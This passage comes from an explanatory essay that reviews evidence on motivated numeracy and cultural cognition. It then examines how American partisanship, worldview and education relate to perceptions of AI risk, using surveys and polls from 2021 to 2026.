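People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics (95 percent confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). But this advantage grew by only an estimated 0.2 percentage points for each unit of numeracy in the regression. If numeracy had no effect on the advantage, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero 94 percent of the time (p = 0.94). Numeracy improved accuracy by about the same amount whether the correct answer was welcome (a coefficient of 0.111) or unwelcome (0.110).

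On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was in the opposite direction, as the science comprehension thesis predicts. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people in the lower half on numeracy and by 2 points in the upper half, though the interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The results for taxes were in the direction of Kahan's pattern but were also not significant (p = 0.069). Each topic had only about 470 readers, so both results are weak evidence. The pooled result is much stronger evidence and directly addresses the objection about samples.

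Other studies have also mostly failed to find the effect. Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results before their own study. The success came from an experiment with Australian adults on the risks of climate change. The failures included studies on refugees and COVID-19, as well as one conducted in Western Europe. Two of the mixed results came from Swedish teams with overlapping members. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, however, list one of these two, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), among the studies that did not find the effect.

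A simple count of the tests gives good and bad ones equal weight. The tests that found no motivated numeracy effect include Ballarini and Sloman's, which had a small sample, and a study of 1,202 people in which one of the shortcuts always gave the correct answer, so participants could get it right without reasoning carefully. But the largest and most careful test also found no effect, and the original estimate was imprecise. The effect is most likely either absent or too small to matter in tasks like this one.

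### Making the table easier

More recent experiments suggest that political bias depends partly on how hard the table is to read. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. In their first experiment, 974 UK residents answered once, then saw the same table again with help.

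Written instructions for the calculation reduced the bias only slightly. In a second experiment, printing the percentages next to the raw numbers reduced it substantially. People determined to reject an unwelcome result could have rejected the percentages too. It seems more likely that many fell back on their beliefs because the arithmetic was difficult or tedious.

Ballarini and Sloman found something similar when they asked some students to choose among written interpretations of the data before answering. Among students with high numeracy, the advantage of a welcome answer was 3 points with the interpretations and 25 without them. Among those with low numeracy, the figures were 11 and 26. But students with low numeracy gave fewer correct answers overall when they had the interpretations. A third of the highly numerate students who saw the interpretations reported suspicions about the study,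 and some guessed that it was testing their bias.

These studies offer some support for the science comprehension thesis. Lack of skill or effort seems to allow political bias, even if greater skill does not remove it. But the studies do not test amplification directly, because Gustafsson and colleagues used numeracy only as a control variable and Ballarini and Sloman had few participants.

### Identity or prior belief

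Even the 9-point advantage for welcome answers may not be entirely due to identity. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, point out that switching the column headings changes both how welcome a result is and how surprising it is. A table showing that gun bans reduce crime is both unwelcome and surprising to a conservative who thinks such bans leave people defenseless. Experiments on nonpolitical subjects have found that people reason differently about conclusions that conflict with their existing beliefs. The design therefore cannot separate loyalty to a group from ordinary reliance on prior beliefs.

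The same problem affects an earlier experiment by Kahan on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems like the one about the bat and the ball. He told participants that the test measured open-minded thinking, then told some that people who accept climate change score higher on it and others that skeptics do. People on each political side rated the test as more valid when they were told their side scored higher, and this difference was largest among those who had scored highest on the test. This pattern could reflect identity defense, but a person who already believes that climate skeptics reason badly also has a reason other than identity to distrust a test on which skeptics do well.

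The original gun experiment hints that prior beliefs matter across party lines. A person with average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed crime rising under the ban than when they showed it falling. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggested that many people across the political spectrum already expected a gun ban to be ineffective.

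Relying on prior beliefs is not necessarily a mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives them a definite role:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence for a claim is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a source that is right two-thirds of the time reports that a claim is true. That report is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds that the claim is true double. For someone who was 80 percent sure, the odds go from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. For someone who was 20 percent sure, they go from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Both people have moved in the same direction by the correct amount, but they are still 56 points apart. Their continued disagreement after seeing the same evidence therefore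 does not prove that either is biased.

Tappin and colleagues built an experiment around this example. Participants rated how likely each of 16 political claims was to be true, with half the claims favoring Democrats and half favoring Republicans. After each rating, they saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew was correct two-thirds of the time. Later they rated all the claims again. A politically biased person would change their ratings more than Bayes' rule prescribes after welcome news, or less than it prescribes after unwelcome news.

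In two studies, the first with 501 Americans, the researchers found little evidence that this bias was greater among people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test. High scorers' final beliefs were closer to those that Bayes' rule prescribes. One limitation is that the task used a single word, which gave skilled reasoners little opportunity to defend their identity by finding flaws in arguments, as Kahan supposes they do.

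The experiment is more useful than the gun tables, though, because it measured what people ended up believing, which can differ from how they judge evidence. In a 1987 study that Tappin and colleagues describe, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than others of research linking coffee to a disease in women, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk considerably.

Kahan replies that prior beliefs may themselves come from identity. If a conservative got the belief that gun bans fail from other conservatives, then holding prior beliefs constant removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. No experiment on adults who already have opinions can fully settle this.

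Stagnaro and colleagues did measure prior beliefs. With those held constant, people were still 8.1 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Whatever their politics, they were 6.1 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer matched their prior belief about the topic. Neither advantage grew with numeracy. The study therefore counts equally against the idea that more numerate people rely more on their prior beliefs and the idea that they defend their identity more effectively.

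### Knowing one's side and knowing one's limits

The experiments with tables provide almost no evidence on whether knowledgeable people are better informed about their group's position. Stagnaro and colleagues chose topics that pretesting had shown to be highly polarizing, so nearly everyone probably knew which answer their party would prefer.

Kahan and colleagues doubt that this kind of knowledge explains much. They argue that finding out what one's friends think takes only ordinary social competence, so people with modest science literacy can do it easily. Their argument is convincing for guns but less so for subjects that friends rarely discuss, such as nanotechnology. Drummond and Fischhoff suspected that many people did not know where their religious group stood on nanotechnology.

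The closest evidence on overconfidence comes from *Contested science* (Said, Fischer and Anders, 2021), in which 354 Americans read short summaries of research on climate change and nanotechnology, half supporting each side. Participants judged which conclusion each summary supported and rated their confidence in that judgment. Some were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while others were about equally confident either way. Participants whose confidence better matched their accuracy were less likely to become more extreme in their beliefs after reading.

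But overconfidence could explain amplification only if knowledgeable people were worse than others at knowing when they are right. Said and colleagues found that people who read the summaries more accurately also tended to know better when they were right, with correlations of about 0.4 on both topics. This is only weak evidence against the overconfidence explanation, because accurate reading is not the same as science literacy.

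### What the climate pattern still requires

The experiments support the claim that politics biases how people read evidence, but they give little support to the claim that this bias grows with numeracy. The failed replication used a different task from the climate surveys, so it does not explain away the amplification found in them.

A difference in time scale could reconcile the two. Participants in the experiments all spend a few minutes with the same evidence, whereas people ordinarily choose what to read for years, and those who know more science probably read more. Small differences in what liberals and conservatives encounter could add up to large differences in belief, even if the best-informed people on each side judge any single piece of evidence as fairly as anyone else. Loyalty might still influence which sources they choose. Testing this would require following the same people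 for years and recording what they read, or teaching science to a randomly chosen group and measuring whether its members' beliefs moved further apart.

The four explanations also make different predictions about new issues on which few people hold firm prior beliefs, which may include AI. If people reason to defend their identity, skill should not affect the gap until positions on the issue become associated with opposing cultural groups. The gap should then widen among skilled people, even if they had no earlier opinion. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of participants that the parties have taken opposite sides, then showing everyone the same evidence.

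If prior beliefs are responsible, there should be little amplification at first, because skilled people would have no firm beliefs about the issue to rely on. Amplification should appear as they form such beliefs, and it should follow each person's own beliefs even when these differ from the party's. Beliefs can be much less stable on a less familiar issue. In the study by Said and colleagues, people's beliefs before and after reading correlated at 0.83 for climate change but only 0.51 for nanotechnology. General beliefs, such as whether government regulation usually works, could complicate this prediction by taking the place of specific ones from the start.

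Knowledge might widen a divide because knowledgeable people are more aware of their group's position. If so, the gap should be wider among them soon after political leaders take sides, because attentive people hear first, and then become similar across levels of knowledge as the news reaches everyone else. Knowledge of politics should also predict the widening better than a science quiz does, and telling all participants where the parties stand should eliminate the widening. This explanation is probably incomplete for climate change, because the gap was still wider among the most science-literate people in 2010, long after the parties' positions had become familiar. It is more plausible for an issue on which the parties have only begun to take positions.

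Overconfidence would make the gap between the parties grow with how much people think they know, rather than with their scores on a knowledge test. Two people who overrate their understanding of a new technology could disagree about it for reasons unrelated to politics, so overconfidence would divide the parties only if loyalty or prior beliefs were already pushing their members in different directions.

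## How far worldview and party divide Americans over AI risk

Kahan expects science literacy to widen divides only on issues with a divisive cultural meaning. Before asking whether it does so for AI risk, researchers need to know how far apart Americans of different worldviews and parties are on average, and whether ordinary people and political leaders treat AI as a contest between two sides.

### Which side should worry more

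If people judge AI the way they judge environmental risks, hierarchical individualists should worry about it less than egalitarian communitarians do, because large companies build it and the usual remedy for its dangers is government regulation.

But AI is also new, unpredictable and disruptive, which gives people who value stability a reason to dislike it. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) predicted that conservatives would see more risk in AI and trust it less, because psychological research links conservatism to a preference for tradition and a stronger reaction to threats. They tested this in five survey experiments, all before the release of ChatGPT.

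In the first, 400 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks read about AI's uses and about the dangers of mass unemployment and of an AI that might "manipulate or hurt humans". They then rated how risky it was to rely on AI for medical diagnosis, for driving cars and in general. People who were one standard deviation more socially conservative rated the risk 0.14 standard deviations higher for diagnosis and 0.22 higher for driverless cars. For AI in general, the question closest to the subject of expert warnings, the difference was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

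The second experiment asked 417 people how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. A separate group had rated the stakes of each task, from diagnosing disease (highest) to evaluating jokes (lowest). More conservative people trusted AI slightly less with the high-stakes tasks (a coefficient of −0.04), and conservatism made no clear difference for the others. Even this tiny effect may be less certain than it looks, because the regression appears to treat each person's 27 answers almost as if they came from 27 people.

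In the third study, 502 people rated either an AI that recommends music or one that drives a car. More conservative people saw more risk in the driving AI (0.27) but not in the music AI (0.04), and people who saw more risk had less trust.

The last two experiments tested arguments meant to appeal to conservatives. In one, 400 Americans read an argument for using AI in healthcare. Some read that it would make access fairer, and others that it would reduce disease and infection, which was meant to appeal to conservatives' concern with purity. The purity argument narrowed the gap in support between liberals and conservatives, but only because liberals were less supportive after reading it than after reading the fairness argument. In the other experiment, conservatives read either a fairness argument or one that combined purity, tradition and patriotism. Their average support was 6.26 after the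 fairness argument and 6.23 after the combined one.

These results show that, where politics made a difference to views of AI before 2022, conservatives were warier. They show little more than that, because the effects were small and the samples were not representative. Castelo and Ward also asked only about particular tools, not hypothetical AI with humanlike abilities in every area, and someone who refuses to ride in a driverless car may still dismiss warnings about extinction.

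### Worldview scales applied to AI

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing the cultural cognition scales on AI. In April and May 2021, the researchers surveyed 3,524 US adults, recruited online to match the census on age, gender, race and region. They also surveyed 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's programs. Most of the students worked in computing while studying, and about 12 percent worked directly in AI.

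The researchers measured four values. They adapted Kahan's questions for individualism and egalitarianism. Technology skepticism meant agreeing with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and risk aversion meant avoiding risks in everyday life. Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

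They answered these questions about AI in general and about six applications: predictive policing, the automation of work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalized content and autonomous weapons. A two-sentence introduction to each application described a possible benefit and a possible harm. Members of the public saw three of the six applications, and the students saw all of them.

For the public sample, the researchers fitted a set of linked regressions they had specified in advance. In this model, values and demographic characteristics could affect how much benefit people expected, and expected benefit could affect support. To see what the values contributed, they fitted the model again without any direct effect of values on the answers. The table shows the percentage of variation each version explained.

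| Answer | With the four values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27 | 13 |
| AI will benefit society | 26 | 11 |
| Support for using AI | 47 | 46 |
| Support for careful management | 24 | 9 |
| Support for government regulation | 20 | 8 |

Adding values greatly improved predictions of every answer except support for using AI. That exception is due to the method, because both versions of the model included expected benefit, which already predicted support very well. The improvement is not all due to cultural worldview, since the table combines all four values, including the belief that technology is dangerous and unmanageable, which partly overlaps with the questions about AI.

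Individualists expected more benefit from AI and were more willing to see it used, as they are with many other technologies. Technology skeptics were less willing. Egalitarians also tended to favor AI, although they are usually warier of new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Egalitarians were even more supportive of autonomous weapons, perhaps because the description mentioned putting fewer service members in danger.

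If individualism and egalitarianism both raise support for AI, the familiar opponents over climate change might not disagree about AI at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

support = 0.1 × *I* + 0.1 × *E*

where *I* is individualism and *E* is egalitarianism, both in standard deviations from the average. A hierarchical individualist (*I* = +1, *E* = −1) scores 0, and so does an egalitarian communitarian (*I* = −1, *E* = +1). An egalitarian individualist scores +0.2 and a hierarchical communitarian −0.2, so the whole divide lies between these two groups.

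Asking people about their party would largely miss such a divide, because Republicans tend to be both hierarchical and individualist, and one trait would raise support while the other lowered it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not compare the four groups, so this is an inference from their separate results for each scale.

With values held constant, conservatives expected less benefit from AI than liberals did and were less willing to see it used, which fits Castelo and Ward's results. Yet they were less supportive of government regulation of AI and more supportive of using AI in predictive policing and autonomous weapons. A poll question about regulation measures attitudes to government as well as to AI.

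The students viewed AI much more favorably than the public did. On five-point scales, they scored 1.17 points higher on support for its use and 0.82 points higher on expecting it to benefit society. But they supported government regulation to the same degree, and careful management slightly more. They were also less individualistic, more egalitarian and less skeptical of technology, so the difference may partly reflect who studies computing rather than what they learn.

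The study's main limitation here is that it measured support for AI rather than perceived risk. A person can expect great benefits from a technology and also fear that it will end in catastrophe. The survey also took place early, when few people expressed strong views about AI.

### The parties in 2025

Four years later, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025. Respondents read a description of AI and rated how risky it would be for society on a five-point scale. Among Democrats, 48.7 percent chose one of the two highest ratings, as did 49.5 percent of independents and 47.0 percent of Republicans. The 1.7-point difference between the parties is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

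Age mattered more, with 57.4 percent of people aged 18 to 25 choosing one of the top two answers, compared with 44.1 percent of those aged 65 and over. The parties also had similar views of AI's benefits, but 54 percent of Democrats supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 45 percent of Republicans. These figures describe each party as a whole, so they don't show whether its more educated members differed more from the other party.

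A June 2025 survey with a different question gave almost the same result, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Fifty-one percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans, including independents who lean toward each party, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

Two other studies found similar results. Clearer Thinking, which runs online studies of psychology and reasoning, asked about 16 concerns over AI and found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports a 13-point gap between the parties in concern about AI's environmental impact.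 The parties often disagree about the environment, but this was the smallest gap for any industry in the poll.

In Pew's surveys from 2021 on, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, but by 2025 the two parties were equally likely to feel this way. This suggests that the parties' trend lines are crossing, rather than that party makes no difference.

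### The gaps of 2026

The best evidence on what happened next comes from YouGov, a polling company that has asked about human extinction since 2023. In April of that year, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. The share concerned had been 3 points higher among conservatives than among liberals and was now 17 points lower.

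The gap was wider on a broader question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll conducted for *The Economist* from September 18 to 21. Fifty-three percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

This 24-point gap and the 1.7-point gap of October 2025 come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the divide changed in a year. The Wisconsin researchers asked how risky AI would be for society and counted the top two of five answers, while YouGov asked how serious the risks were and reported only the strongest answer. Two parties could have equal shares of worried people and still differ in how many are extremely worried.

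Questions about the pace of AI show the same problem. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In a late September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Republicans may have become less worried over the summer, or the results may differ because the pollsters used different panels and answer options.

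The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania avoided this difficulty by asking some questions in the same words in February–March and again in June–July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers about 1,300 adults in each round, most of whom took part in both. In the table, each party includes people who lean toward it.

| Percentage who | Democrats, spring | Republicans, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, summer |
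|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | 45 | 38 | 41 | 36 |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | 80 | 58 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57 | 39 | 69 | 54 |

In samples of this size, a gap between the parties of less than about 7 points could easily be due to chance. The gap over AI's overall impact is therefore doubtful, while the gaps over regulation and data centers are clearly real. None of the three gaps grew between spring and summer. If Americans were rapidly splitting into opposing camps over AI in general, these gaps should have widened somewhat, though the second round ended two months before the September polls.

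### Four different worries

"AI risk" covers several dangers, and the parties need not divide over all of them in the same way.

YouGov's repeated question on extinction shows a moderate partisan gap that opened recently. The gap was smaller, 46 percent of Democrats to 37 percent of Republicans, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, used milder wording and found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That total is compatible with a wide partisan divide, because the remaining 27 percent could in principle include nearly all Republicans.

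The same poll contains better evidence of agreement on policy. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. If Republicans were only 30 percent of the sample and made up everyone who did not support the standards, more than half of Republicans would still have supported them.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public would rather slow AI development than stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is weaker evidence of unity than it first appears, because hardly anyone favors letting AI escape human control. People who agree that AI should stay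 under control can still disagree about how likely it is to escape, which is the kind of belief that cultural cognition concerns.

Democrats and Republicans differ more over AI's effect on jobs than over its overall impact. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm employment over the next ten years. In the spring, 35 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans worried about losing their own job or hours. Yet the AP-NORC poll found that most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers. Republicans placed more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats placed more on limiting environmental harm.

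Data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are the most concrete of the four worries and have become an issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in about four months. This is nearly the opposite of polarization, since both parties moved the same way and Republicans, who had been more favorable, moved slightly further. A data center affects its neighbors' electricity bills and surroundings whatever their politics, and people have more reason to judge it on those effects than on their party's view of AI.

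### Whether AI has a divisive cultural meaning

A large average gap between groups is one sign that an issue has a divisive cultural meaning. Converting percentage gaps into rough correlations allows a comparison between AI and older controversies. If the parties were equal in size, the gap between 53 and 29 percent would correspond to a correlation of about 0.24 between party and calling AI's risks very serious. The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives over extinction would correspond to about 0.17, and the Wisconsin result to about 0.02. In the smaller sample of Pennycook and colleagues, the correlations with party were 0.45 for global warming and 0.25 for the Big Bang, in absolute value.

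On this scale, the most divisive AI question of 2026 is about as divisive as the Big Bang and much less divisive than global warming. The comparison probably understates the AI figures somewhat, because grouping answers into two categories lowers a correlation.

Most Americans so far do not see AI as a partisan issue. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Fox News (2026) found in April that voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 51 to 46 percent, a difference within the margin of error. In an NBC News poll that The Washington Times (2026) covered in March, a third of voters called both parties inadequate on AI and another quarter saw little difference between them. AI was also a low priority. In a May and June poll by the magazine The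 Argument, 6 percent of voters ranked it among their top two issues.

Public impressions are an imperfect guide, as the pilot ratings of Pennycook and colleagues showed. Still, a position can hardly signal loyalty to a party if half of the party's supporters do not think their party is better on the issue.

The behavior of leaders is harder to interpret. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage, which gives Republicans a clear signal from their own side. But the heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. People who admired industry could dismiss warnings about climate change as an attack on it, but some of the warnings about AI come from the industry's own leaders. Hierarchical individualists therefore receive conflicting advice from two sources they might ordinarily trust.

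Views of AI companies have become more partisan. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in the United States. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it was 12 points higher, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also had better reputations among Republicans.

Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier that year, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, after it refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The contrast with OpenAI suggests that people judge an AI company partly by its relations with the administration, although the companies differ in other ways.

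Party control of the White House may also explain part of the gap over regulation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats who say in 2026 that the government has done too little may be expressing disapproval of Trump as well as fear of AI. But 58 percent of Republicans also said this in Annenberg's summer survey, which implies some criticism of their own president.

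The change in who worries also counts against Castelo and Ward's proposal that conservatives disliked AI because of a lasting sensitivity to threat. If that were the reason, conservatives should have remained the more worried side, but on both the Pew and YouGov questions they did not. Political context fits the timing better, but so does the possibility that liberals responded more to the events and warnings of those years, and no survey has yet distinguished between these two explanations.

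The evidence suggests that AI had not acquired a divisive cultural meaning by the autumn of 2026, at least not one comparable to that of climate change. Evidence of a partisan divide is weakest for data centers, where the parties are moving together, and strongest for how serious people think AI's risks are, where a gap has appeared and the president has taken a side. But 44 percent of conservatives still worried about extinction, and neither party's supporters had much confidence in their own leaders on AI. The gap could harden quickly if Democratic leaders made slowing AI a party cause, or shrink if a serious accident alarmed everyone.

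This evidence rests mainly on questions about party and ideology. The only detailed study with worldview scales dates from 2021, and its results hint at a divide that such questions would miss. A survey from 2025 or earlier that finds no amplification between the parties is therefore weak evidence against cultural cognition, because the theory predicted none. A fairer test would use data from late 2026 onward, with questions about how serious the danger is and separate measures of hierarchy and individualism.

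## Does science literacy widen the divide over AI?

Unlike the science comprehension thesis, cultural cognition makes different predictions depending on whether AI has a divisive cultural meaning.

| | If AI lacks a divisive meaning | If AI has a divisive meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Science comprehension thesis | The gap narrows as literacy rises | The gap narrows as literacy rises |
| Cultural cognition | The gap does not widen | The gap widens as literacy rises |

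The two accounts barely conflict in the first case. On an ordinary issue, Kahan expects science-literate people to agree with one another more than other people do, so a narrowing gap would be consistent with both accounts. An unchanged gap would be only weak evidence against the science comprehension thesis. A survey can distinguish between the accounts only if AI is already divisive at the time.

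Opinion on AI probably was not politically polarized in 2025. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, liberals and conservatives differed that year by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in how favorably they viewed AI science and scientists, compared with 1.32 points for climate science in 2023. A gap over how serious AI's risks are has opened since then.

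### The closest studies

Nobody yet knows whether science literacy widens the divide over AI, because no published study appears to have run a full test. Such a test needs a score from a test of science literacy or numeracy; a measure of worldview, ideology or party; a question about the dangers of AI; and a regression that includes the interaction between the first two. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* had the equivalent of all four for immigration.

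The kind of AI researchers ask about may be as big an obstacle as the missing quizzes. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published since 2011 and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad humanlike abilities, was almost absent from the empirical work. Warnings about extinction mostly concern systems of that kind, so researchers could measure literacy and worldview perfectly and still not learn how people view the AI those warnings are about.

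Wen and Chen's *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology* comes closest to a full test. They surveyed 502 people in Taiwan in February 2020. All had used everyday AI such as spam filters or voice assistants, and none had studied AI formally or worked in the field. Wen and Chen measured ideology through opinions on eight referendum issues, including same-sex marriage, the death penalty and a nuclear power plant. They tested knowledge of AI with a 16-mark quiz, on which the average score was 8.4, and separately asked people how much they thought they knew.

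Two of the three questions about risk were whether AI will threaten human society and whether it will challenge its continuity, which is close to what experts have warned about. Average agreement with the three was 2.86 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint.

Wen and Chen conclude that science news and knowledge predict attitudes to AI better than ideology does. Their results support this for the perceived benefits of AI and for regulation. People who paid more attention to science news saw more benefit in AI, people with higher quiz scores supported regulating it more, and ideology had no clear relation to perceived benefit. But ideology did predict perceived risk. More liberal people saw less risk, as did people who thought they knew a lot about AI.

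This is the reverse of the American pattern in 2026. Wen and Chen expected ideology to matter more as AI became more powerful, because conservatives would grow more concerned, but in the United States liberals grew more concerned instead.

Another flaw in the quiz is that a low score could reflect fear of AI as well as ignorance. One question asked what AI could do at present, and respondents lost a mark for answering that it could take over the world or control their minds. Someone frightened of AI would be more likely to choose those answers and so score lower, which would make knowledgeable people look calmer than they are. Only a few marks depend on such answers, but a quiz used to test whether knowledge changes worry should not include any.

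Even with a flawless quiz, Wen and Chen could not have shown whether knowledge widens the ideological divide over AI, because they entered ideology and knowledge as separate predictors without estimating an interaction between them. The sample also included few people with little schooling, since 79 percent had at least a bachelor's degree.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had a better measure of identity and seven times as many respondents. Their study ranks second because they did not examine how attitudes related to science literacy, and they asked about support for AI rather than fear of it.

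*Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* is less directly relevant. It uses 2023 survey data from Israel on political camp and knowledge of technology, but respondents rated their own knowledge, for instance their familiarity with coding. The study is also about the use of AI in government decisions, and a person's view on that may depend mainly on who is in government.

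Experiments on AI have found some of the bias that cultural cognition requires. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two preregistered experiments with German citizens on AI in city services, self-driving cars and predictions of reoffending. People's attitudes toward AI led to motivated reasoning in all three areas, while their preferences about regulation did so only in some cases.

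These results fit the explanation based on prior beliefs at least as well as the one based on identity, because an attitude toward AI is not the same as loyalty to a group. The bias that Stagnaro and colleagues found was no larger among more numerate people, so bias alone doesn't produce amplification.

### Party and education in the polls

Most polls don't include a science quiz, so the remaining evidence uses education instead. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no relation between education and perceived risk. The share who saw AI as very or extremely risky for society was 48.3 percent among people with a high school education or less, 49.2 percent among those with some college and 48.1 percent among those with a four-year degree.

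Answers to other questions did differ by education. The share who saw AI as very or extremely beneficial for society rose from 20.8 percent in the least educated group to 27.8 percent in the most educated, and support for federal funding of AI research rose from 35.2 to 54.5 percent. More educated people were more enthusiastic about AI but no less worried about it.

The flat figures for risk are averages across the parties, so they could hide a widening gap. But the small overall difference between the parties sets a rough limit on how much the average can hide. Suppose 40 percent of each party's supporters have a four-year degree. Then

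overall gap = 0.4 × gap among graduates + 0.6 × gap among everyone else

The overall gap was 1.7 points, with Democrats more worried. If there was no gap among people without degrees, the gap among graduates was about 4 points (1.7 divided by their 0.4 share). But given sampling error, the true overall gap could have been about 6 points, which would allow a gap of 15 points among graduates.

The gap among graduates could be still larger only if the pattern were reversed among less educated people, with Republicans more worried than Democrats. This is possible, since people can dislike AI for different reasons at different levels of education. The survey therefore makes a large divide like the one over climate unlikely among educated Americans in 2025, but does not rule out a moderate one.

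No 2026 poll appears to have published results by party and education together, so the party gap at each level of education cannot be calculated. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, has one set of columns for party and another for college education. CBS News (2026), which polled 2,058 adults in May, also reported the two separately, and gave education only for white respondents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center divided its summer results by party, age and use of AI, but not by education.

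Separate columns cannot replace a joint breakdown. The table below gives three invented sets of results, each showing the percentage worried about AI in four equal-sized groups.

| | Democrats, no degree | Republicans, no degree | Democrats, degree | Republicans, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap stays the same | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Gap widens | 45 | 45 | 55 | 35 |
| Gap narrows | 55 | 35 | 45 | 45 |

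In every row, 50 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans are worried, as are 45 percent of people with a degree and 45 percent of those without one. Readers therefore can't tell from these four totals alone whether the partisan gap is wider, narrower or the same among people with a degree.

The pollsters have the individual answers and could easily break them down by party and education together, but one ordinary poll would not settle much. AIPI's sample included 320 people with a college education, of whom perhaps 115 were Democrats and 110 Republicans, so the margin of error on the party gap among them would be about 13 points. Testing whether that gap is wider than the one among people without a college education means measuring the difference between the two, which would have a margin of about 16 points. Combining several polls that used the same question would reduce these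 margins.

Some surveys record how much people have heard about AI, which is closer to attention than to literacy. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 39 percent expected it to affect society negatively, compared with 41 percent of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were more likely to expect a positive effect (20 percent against 13) and half as likely to be unsure (8 percent against 16).

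Counting unsure people as not worried can make the gap between the parties seem to widen with information, even if the disagreement among people with opinions stays the same. Suppose the parties differ by 20 points among people who have an opinion, however much they have heard about AI. If 8 percent of the well-informed and 16 percent of the less informed are unsure, the measured gaps will be 18.4 and 16.8 points. The distortion is small here, but it would be much larger for people who had heard nothing about AI, half of whom were unsure.

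### Why education is a poor substitute

A degree partly reflects what someone knows about science, but it also affects where they work, and so how they encounter AI. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of American workers to examine why Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do. In early 2026, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans reported frequent use. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for education, and it reversed when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries.

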